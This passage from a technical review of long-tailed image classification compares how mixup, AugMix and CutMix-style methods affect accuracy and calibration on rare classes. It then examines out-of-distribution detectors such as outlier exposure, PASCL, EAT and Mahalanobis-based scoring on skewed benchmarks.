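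The calibration figures are hard to compare across studies. Sanchez Aimar and colleagues measured an ECE of 9.6% for ordinary mixup, compared with 32.7% in the table. Accuracy was about 40% in both studies, so if the networks were overconfident throughout, their average confidence was about 50% in one and 72% in the other. This gap matters for their conclusion that Remix and UniMix tend to sacrifice calibration, because they compare their own mixup result with Remix and UniMix results from Xu and colleagues. In Xu and colleagues' study, the ECE of Remix was only 0.8 points higher than that of mixup, and the ECE of UniMix was 5.6 points lower.

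The gains from mixing also shrink when all the methods use the same training set-up. In *TopoMix*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) reran several of them on the same benchmark. Standard training reached 39.2%, mixup 39.5%, Remix 40.2%, Balanced-Mixup 40.7% and TopoMix 41.0%. Balanced-Mixup chooses each image's partner with a class-balanced sampler. TopoMix varies the mixing weight smoothly across the image, so a dog may dominate one corner and a fox another, and sets the label by the average weight.

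Their results for ImageNet-LT with a 32-layer network show how little of the benefit reaches rare classes:

| Training | Common | Medium | Rare |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 61.7% | 30.2% | 5.0% |
| Mixup | 62.9% | 32.0% | 5.1% |
| Remix | 62.4% | 32.5% | 5.9% |
| Balanced-Mixup | 61.9% | 33.2% | 5.7% |
| TopoMix | 64.0% | 33.6% | 6.1% |

Mixup gained 1.2 points on common classes and 0.2 on rare ones. TopoMix also gained more on common classes than on rare ones, and even with ResNet-50 it classified only 7.5% of the rare images correctly. In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, a ResNet-50 with a retrained last layer and no mixup reached 29.5% accuracy on rare classes. The training schedules differ, but this 22-point gap is far larger than any difference between mixing methods. Someone who needs accuracy on rare classes should therefore rebalance the classifier before choosing a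 form of mixup.

How much rebalancing helps also depends on the class shares after deployment. Sanchez Aimar and colleagues compare methods on test sets with different skews, using an imbalance factor of 50 for both skewed versions:

| Training | Skewed like the training data | Balanced | Skewed the opposite way |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 63.3% | 41.4% | 17.5% |
| MiSLAS | 58.8% | 46.8% | 32.1% |
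| Balanced product of experts | 65.1% | 52.0% | 36.1% |

If foxes are as rare in deployment as in training, MiSLAS lowers overall accuracy by 4.5 points because its extra "fox" answers are more often wrong. Giving the balanced product of experts the test set's actual class shares raised its accuracy to 70.3% and 46.1% on the two skewed sets.

### How calibration differs by class

Zhong and colleagues say that networks are more likely to be overconfident on common classes than on rare ones. A network can also be extremely overconfident about images of rare classes. Both can be true of the same network, because one can group results by the predicted class or by the image's true class.

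Take a balanced test with 100 dogs and 100 foxes, after training on data with few foxes. The network recognises 99 dogs and calls one a fox. It recognises 30 foxes and calls 70 of them dogs. Suppose its confidence is 90% whenever it answers "dog" and 70% whenever it answers "fox":

| Group | Confidence | Accuracy | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer "dog" | 90% | 59% | 31 points overconfident |
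| Answer "fox" | 70% | 97% | 27 points underconfident |
| Dog in the picture | 90% | 99% | 9 points underconfident |
| Fox in the picture | 84% | 30% | 54 points overconfident |

The answer "dog" is right less often than its confidence suggests, while the answer "fox" is almost always right. But at a fox sanctuary, the network would be confidently wrong about most of the animals. Lowering the scores for "dog" and raising those for "fox" reduces both problems. Label-aware smoothing and score correction try to make both changes, which a single temperature can't do.

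Zhong and colleagues plotted the predicted probabilities for common, medium and rare classes. As intended, label-aware smoothing made them much lower for common and medium classes and slightly higher for rare ones, but predicted probabilities alone don't show whether confidence matches accuracy. The ECE values in their main comparisons cover all classes together, so they don't show how much of the improvement reaches rare classes.

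Another measurement by Sanchez Aimar and colleagues gives the most direct evidence that mixup can help calibration at class level. They averaged the predicted probabilities for each class over a balanced test set. If the classifiers had no preference for any class, these averages would be equal. Stronger mixing brought the combined classifiers' averages closer to equal up to $\alpha = 0.4$, but moved them further apart beyond that. Equal averages don't guarantee that individual predictions are calibrated, but unequal averages show that some classes get too much probability overall.

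### Distortions that keep the label

These comparisons on skewed data don't include AugMix, so the evidence for or against it is indirect. AugMix keeps one-class labels, so a fox photograph is never labelled partly "dog". But it doesn't correct the skew, because a class with 1% of the photographs also supplies 1% of the terms in the consistency loss. That loss is also zero when the network gives a fox and both its distorted copies the same wrong prediction.

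Once the network has memorised the few original fox images, AugMix's consistency loss can teach it to give their distorted copies the same correct label. This may help rare classes more than common ones, since networks learn much of their tolerance to distortion separately for each class. However, the distorted copies don't show any new animals or poses.

The closest test in these studies combined the balanced product of experts with AutoAugment or RandAugment, which, like AugMix, distort images without mixing labels. On CIFAR-100-LT, AutoAugment raised accuracy by 2.7 points at an imbalance factor of 100 and by 1.2 points at a factor of 10. On iNaturalist, a skewed collection of wildlife photographs, RandAugment lowered accuracy from 75.0% to 73.5%, although longer training raised it to 76.9%. Such distortions can help with skewed data, but these averages don't show which classes gained.

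Augmentation can harm some classes even when every class has plenty of examples. In *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (2022), Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun showed that random cropping, a standard way to improve average accuracy on ImageNet, lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy on barn spiders from 68% to 46%.

Kirichenko and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, traced many such losses to classes that are ambiguous, often appear in the same picture or differ only in fine details. Augmentation changes which of two similar classes the network prefers. Some of the apparent errors disappeared when the researchers used labels that allow several correct answers per image, but others were real. Choosing augmentations separately for the affected classes recovered some of the lost accuracy. That remedy is harder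 to apply to rare classes, because a designer needs enough held-out images of a class to notice that augmentation harms it.

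## Telling rare classes from unfamiliar inputs

A network whose training set has only five photographs of foxes tends to give low confidence to a sixth, and also to an animal that belongs to none of its classes. A detector that flags low-confidence inputs as unfamiliar therefore rejects many foxes along with the unknown animals.

### One threshold, three rejection rates

Suppose that confidence follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.10 in each group, and that its mean is 0.85 for common classes, 0.62 for rare classes and 0.60 for unfamiliar inputs. The detector rejects everything below a threshold:

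| Threshold | Common rejected | Rare rejected | Unfamiliar rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.60 | 0.6% | 42.1% | 50.0% |
| 0.70 | 6.7% | 78.8% | 84.1% |
| 0.77 | 21.2% | 93.3% | 95.5% |

A threshold of 0.77 catches almost all unfamiliar inputs but also rejects 93% of the rare images. If rare classes make up 5% of the known inputs, the rejection rate for all known inputs is 25%, and someone who sees only that figure can't tell that nearly all the rare images were rejected.

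Moving the threshold doesn't help, because the AUROC for rare against unfamiliar inputs is only 55.6%, which is close to guessing, compared with 96.1% for common against unfamiliar ones. The overall AUROC depends on how many rare images the test set contains. It is 94.1% if they make up 5% of the known inputs and 75.9% if they make up half, so a skewed test set hides the problem.

### Outlier exposure and its uniform target

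Outlier exposure, which Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich introduced in 2019, trains the network on additional images from outside its classes, called auxiliary outliers. Each outlier gets a uniform target, which gives all $K$ classes the same probability:

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{CE}(\text{known images}) + \lambda \cdot \left(-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p_k(\text{outlier})\right)$$

With ten classes, the second term is lowest when every class gets 10%, which makes low confidence a better sign of an unfamiliar input.

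The uniform target works less well when labels are skewed. Feng, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection with Refined Separate Class Learning*, call it an ineffective prior for such data. They don't spell out why, but a small calculation suggests one reason. Suppose the network can't distinguish foxes from certain outliers, that training includes ten of these outliers for every fox, and that $\lambda = 0.5$ gives each outlier half the weight of a known image. The loss is then lowest when the probability of "fox" is

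$$\frac{1 + 10 \times 0.5 \times 0.1}{1 + 10 \times 0.5} = 25\%$$

If a common class has ten dog images for every similar outlier, the same calculation gives a confidence of 95.7%. Outliers therefore reduce confidence much more for rare classes. Real ratios can be more extreme. Experiments on CIFAR-100-LT typically use 300,000 auxiliary outliers, and the smallest class has five images.

The two parts of the loss may also conflict. For an unclear image of a known class, the best prediction is close to the class frequencies, which favour common classes, but the uniform target penalises that same prediction on an outlier.

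### PASCL and the long-tailed benchmark

*Partial and Asymmetric Contrastive Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Long-Tailed Recognition* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) introduced the benchmark that most later studies use. The networks train on CIFAR-10-LT, CIFAR-100-LT or ImageNet-LT, but the test images of known classes come from balanced sets. For the CIFAR datasets, the unfamiliar inputs come from six collections, including textures, house numbers and indoor scenes. Images in these collections that show a known class count as known. For ImageNet-LT, the auxiliary outliers come from 500 additional classes and the unfamiliar test images from 1,000 others, with no overlap.

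They first trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 and on its skewed version, with an imbalance factor of 100:

| Method | AUROC, balanced | AUROC, skewed | Accuracy, balanced | Accuracy, skewed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confidence, standard training | 85.86% | 72.28% | 93.45% | 72.34% |
| Outlier exposure | 96.68% | 89.92% | 92.81% | 73.30% |
| One extra class for outliers | 96.92% | 92.89% | 91.44% | 66.41% |

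Every method got worse at detection. Outlier exposure lost 6.8 points of AUROC, while a method that assigns all outliers to one extra class lost only 4.0. This difference is consistent with the argument against the uniform target, but the extra-class method also had lower accuracy on the known classes.

Some of the drop may come from the smaller training set instead of the skew, because CIFAR-10-LT has about 12,400 training images and CIFAR-10 has 50,000. Training on a balanced set of 12,400 images would separate the two causes. But plots of the network's features suggest that skew matters. After outlier exposure on the skewed data, outliers overlapped heavily with rare classes such as horses and ships but stayed apart from common ones such as airplanes. After training on balanced data, they were well separated from every class.

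Wang and colleagues combined outlier exposure with three standard corrections for skewed labels, and each correction slightly lowered the AUROC on CIFAR-10-LT.

PASCL adds a contrastive loss, which acts on the distances between images in the network's feature space. The loss draws images of the same rare class together and pushes them away from outliers and other rare classes. It leaves out common classes, because they are already easy to separate from outliers and would dominate the loss. It also doesn't draw outliers together, since they may have nothing in common. A final step tunes a separate copy of the last layer and the normalisation layers on known images, correcting for how common each class is.

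Compared with outlier exposure, PASCL raised the AUROC from 89.77% to 90.99% on CIFAR-10-LT, but only from 72.91% to 73.32% on CIFAR-100-LT, a difference smaller than the usual variation between runs. Accuracy improved more, rising from 20.90% to 36.26% on the rare classes of ImageNet-LT. Much of this gain probably comes from the final tuning. On CIFAR-100-LT, the contrastive loss raised overall accuracy by 1.3 points and the tuning added another 2.8.

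### Pasting rare objects onto new backgrounds

*EAT* (Wei, Wang and Zhang, 2023) bases its method partly on CutMix. EAT pastes a patch from a rare-class image onto a common-class image or an outlier and, unlike ordinary CutMix, gives the result only the rare label. *The Majority Can Help The Minority* (2021) had already used CutMix to create more rare-class images, but only to improve accuracy.

If all five fox photographs show snow, EAT can paste the same foxes onto a beach or into a kitchen, which AugMix can't do. Outliers make especially useful backgrounds because the network also trains on them as outliers, so only the pasted patch indicates the label "fox". But every patch comes from one of the five photographs, so EAT adds no new animals or poses.

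The patch may also contain only snow, which makes the label "fox" wrong. Wei and colleagues therefore give the composite images a weight of only 0.05 in the loss.

EAT also replaces the uniform target for outliers with several extra classes, 3 on CIFAR-10-LT and 30 on CIFAR-100-LT. During training, each outlier's label is the extra class to which the network currently assigns the highest probability. The detector's score is the total probability of the extra classes, averaged over three classifiers that share the same features. A final tuning step on images from the known classes corrects for class imbalance, much as in PASCL.

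To measure what each part contributes, Wei and colleagues removed one at a time and tested detection on house numbers:

| Version | CIFAR-10-LT, AUROC | CIFAR-10-LT, accuracy | CIFAR-100-LT, AUROC | CIFAR-100-LT, accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full EAT | 97.92% | 81.31% | 83.11% | 46.23% |
| Without CutMix | 96.62% | 79.63% | 79.52% | 43.93% |
| Without extra outlier classes | 84.91% | 77.48% | 74.04% | 46.68% |
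| Without final tuning | 96.10% | 78.49% | 81.77% | 43.34% |
| One classifier | 97.08% | 80.38% | 80.70% | 45.82% |

CutMix improved the AUROC by 1.3 and 3.6 points and accuracy by about 2 points. The extra classes improved detection more, although the table may exaggerate their value. Without them, EAT did worse than ordinary outlier exposure, which reached 95.10% and 77.61% on the same tests.

The evidence for CutMix is limited because house numbers are the only unfamiliar inputs in this comparison. Wei and colleagues say that most methods' results fluctuate on them, and PASCL's AUROC had a standard deviation of 2.2 points between runs on CIFAR-100-LT. Pasting also makes rare classes more frequent in training, so some of the gain may come from better balance rather than new backgrounds. The comparison also has no separate results for rare classes.

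Wei and colleagues do report accuracy on rare and common classes separately for ImageNet-LT. EAT reached 34.12% on rare classes and 59.46% on common ones, while PASCL reached 36.26% and 54.73%. EAT's higher overall accuracy therefore came from common classes, even though its augmentation targets rare ones.

Networks still classify few known images correctly when they are set to reject most unfamiliar inputs. Wei and colleagues counted how many of CIFAR-100's 10,000 known test images a network accepts and classifies correctly when its threshold catches 95% of the unfamiliar inputs. The average over the six collections was 2,215 for outlier exposure, 2,358 for PASCL and 2,540 for EAT, so even the best of the three gives a correct answer for only about a quarter of the known images.

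### Little direct evidence on mixup and AugMix

EAT's ablation is the clearest test of mixing for this problem, but it doesn't include mixup or AugMix, and neither method appears in the main comparisons on the long-tailed benchmark. *MARVEL* (2026), which proposes a detector for medical images, mentions that Mehta and colleagues combined mixup with prototype learning to detect unfamiliar skin lesions. Prototype learning represents each class by a typical example. Testing only the combination wouldn't show how much mixup contributes.

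Wei and colleagues provide some indirect evidence from GLMC ("global and local mixture consistency"), a method for skewed data. On skewed CIFAR-100, it raised accuracy from a standard network's 40.97% to 54.51%, but raised AUROC only from 61.00% to 65.01%. Adding EAT raised the AUROC to 73.07% and lowered accuracy to 52.30%. So a method can classify skewed data well and still detect unfamiliar inputs poorly, though these results don't isolate the effect of mixing.

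In theory, ordinary mixup could make rare classes harder to tell from unfamiliar inputs, because it gives rare classes the softest labels when one class dominates the data. If the model's confidence follows the labels, its confidence on rare images would be closer to its confidence on unfamiliar ones. AugMix avoids this risk because it keeps one-class labels, but whether it helps separate the two groups is an open question.

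### Separate treatment of common and rare classes

Feng and colleagues cite earlier work, COCL, which found that networks trained on skewed data also often assign unfamiliar inputs to common classes. Their method, refined separate class learning, therefore uses one contrastive loss to separate outliers from rare classes and another to separate outliers from common classes. It also has an extra class for outliers.

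The method has two refinements. One selects auxiliary outliers according to whether the network finds them similar to common classes, to rare classes or to neither. The other changes the strength of the contrastive losses for each class. These losses divide similarities by a temperature, which here is a training setting and doesn't recalibrate confidence. For a class $c$, it is

$$\hat{\tau}_c = \tau\left(1 - \sqrt{\frac{e}{E}}\sqrt{\hat{n}_c}\right)$$

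where $e$ is the current epoch, $E$ is the total number of epochs, and $\hat{n}_c$ is the class size divided by the square root of the sum of all squared class sizes. A lower temperature makes the loss push or pull harder. On CIFAR-100-LT, the temperature of the largest class ends at 45% of its starting value and that of the smallest at 95%, so this refinement hardly affects the rarest classes.

In an ablation on CIFAR-100-LT, the extra outlier class alone gave an AUROC of 73.93%. Adding the two contrastive losses raised it to 74.15%, and refining both the choice of outliers and the temperatures raised it to 76.11%. These refinements therefore mattered more than the losses alone.

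### Using relations between images

*Exploiting Inter-Sample Information for Long-tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Udayangani, Dolatabadi and colleagues, 2025) starts from a network pretrained on other data. The method updates the network's normalisation statistics for the new images, then links each image to those with the most similar features. A graph network combines the features of linked images, so the representation of a fox image can include information from similar images. Training uses the same loss as outlier exposure.

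The next table shows how the methods perform on CIFAR-100-LT in the two studies. Rare classes are the smaller half of the classes, and dashes mark missing results:

| Method | Udayangani and colleagues: AUROC | Rare accuracy | Feng and colleagues: AUROC | Rare accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outlier exposure | 72.91% | 18.04% | 72.85% | 19.32% |
| PASCL | 73.32% | 26.68% | 73.10% | 19.35% |
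| EAT | 75.45% | 27.86% | 72.97% | – |
| Refined separate class learning | – | – | 76.11% | 22.86% |
| Pretraining, confidence | 79.04% | 38.22% | – | – |
| Pretraining and graph | 85.09% | 51.17% | – | – |

All of these methods use auxiliary outliers. Only comparisons within a study are reliable, since the two studies' values for PASCL's rare-class accuracy differ. Feng and colleagues report an overall accuracy of 39.95% for PASCL, close to the 40.33% that Wang and colleagues measured before the final tuning step, so Feng and colleagues may have left that step out.

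The graph method has the largest lead, but it depends on pretraining. Without pretraining, adding the graph raised the AUROC on CIFAR-100-LT by only 1 point and lowered it on CIFAR-10-LT from 89.77% to 84.25%. The pretraining images came from a small-image version of ImageNet that includes many trucks and ships, so the network had already seen many examples of these classes, which are rare in CIFAR-10-LT. At test time, the graph also links test images to each other, so the score for one image can depend on which others are tested with it.

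The differences are smaller for rare classes on ImageNet-LT, where both new methods improved detection much more than they improved rare-class accuracy. In Udayangani and colleagues' comparison, the graph method reached an AUROC of 74.76% and a rare-class accuracy of 38.31%, compared with 68.00% and 36.26% for PASCL. In Feng and colleagues' comparison, refined separate class learning reached 78.90% and 30.66%, compared with 68.63% and 29.51% for PASCL.

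Neither AUROC nor rare-class accuracy gives the share of rare images that a detector rejects, because AUROC combines all known classes and rare-class accuracy ignores rejection. Udayangani and colleagues plot errors class by class for a pretrained network without the graph, and report that it misclassified rare-class images as outliers much more often than common-class images.

### Is complex training necessary?

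Collecting auxiliary outliers is a practical burden because the images can't overlap with the known classes. Peng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *VMF-GOS*, avoid this by generating artificial outliers in the network's feature space. Peng, Chen and Gu (2026), in *Is Complex Training Necessary for Long-Tailed OOD Detection?*, use no outliers in training at all. They train an ordinary classifier with a correction for how common each class is, and improve only the detector.

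The detector builds on the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's features are from the nearest class average and gives less weight to directions in which known images vary a lot. When the data is skewed, the feature vectors of rare classes tend to be longer, which distorts the distances. Rare classes also have too few images to show how their features vary. Five images, for example, can show variation in at most four directions of a feature space with hundreds of dimensions.

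The new detector scales every feature vector to length 1 and estimates one pattern of variation from all classes together. If $z$ is the scaled vector, $\mu_c$ the average for class $c$ and $\Sigma$ the shared covariance matrix, with a small constant added along its diagonal for stability, the score is

$$s(x) = \min_c \,(z - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z - \mu_c)$$

A high score means the input is probably unfamiliar. With the simple classifier, the original distance was no better than guessing, with an AUROC of 46.49% on CIFAR-10-LT and 50.40% on CIFAR-100-LT. The new detector reached 85.67% and 78.35%. It led the energy score, a common detector computed from the classifier's raw scores, by only 0.6 and 4.9 points.

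The best network and detector in their comparison reached 82.61% on CIFAR-100-LT. Peng and colleagues emphasise that the simple method retains about 95% of this figure, but it retains only 87% of the gain over guessing, which gives 50%. Judging by their efficiency scores, the best network took nearly 12 times as long to train as the simple method and scored 4.3 points higher. PASCL, trained without auxiliary outliers, took about 4.5 times as long and scored only 1 point higher, so the simple method is a reasonable choice on this dataset.

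The comparison is less fair to EAT because it applies the same six detectors to every network, and none of them uses EAT's extra outlier classes. With these detectors, EAT's best AUROC on CIFAR-10-LT was 79.57%, compared with 92.87% in its original evaluation. The test sets also differ, so the gap isn't due to the detectors alone.

The simple method did much worse on a skewed set of 100 ImageNet classes, where the unfamiliar images came from other ImageNet classes. Its AUROC was 63.47%, while PASCL without auxiliary outliers reached 88.26% with the same detector. Its overall accuracy was also lower, at 46.40% compared with 66.30% for PASCL. Peng and colleagues don't report accuracy on rare classes, so it is unclear whether simple training protects them on any of the three datasets.
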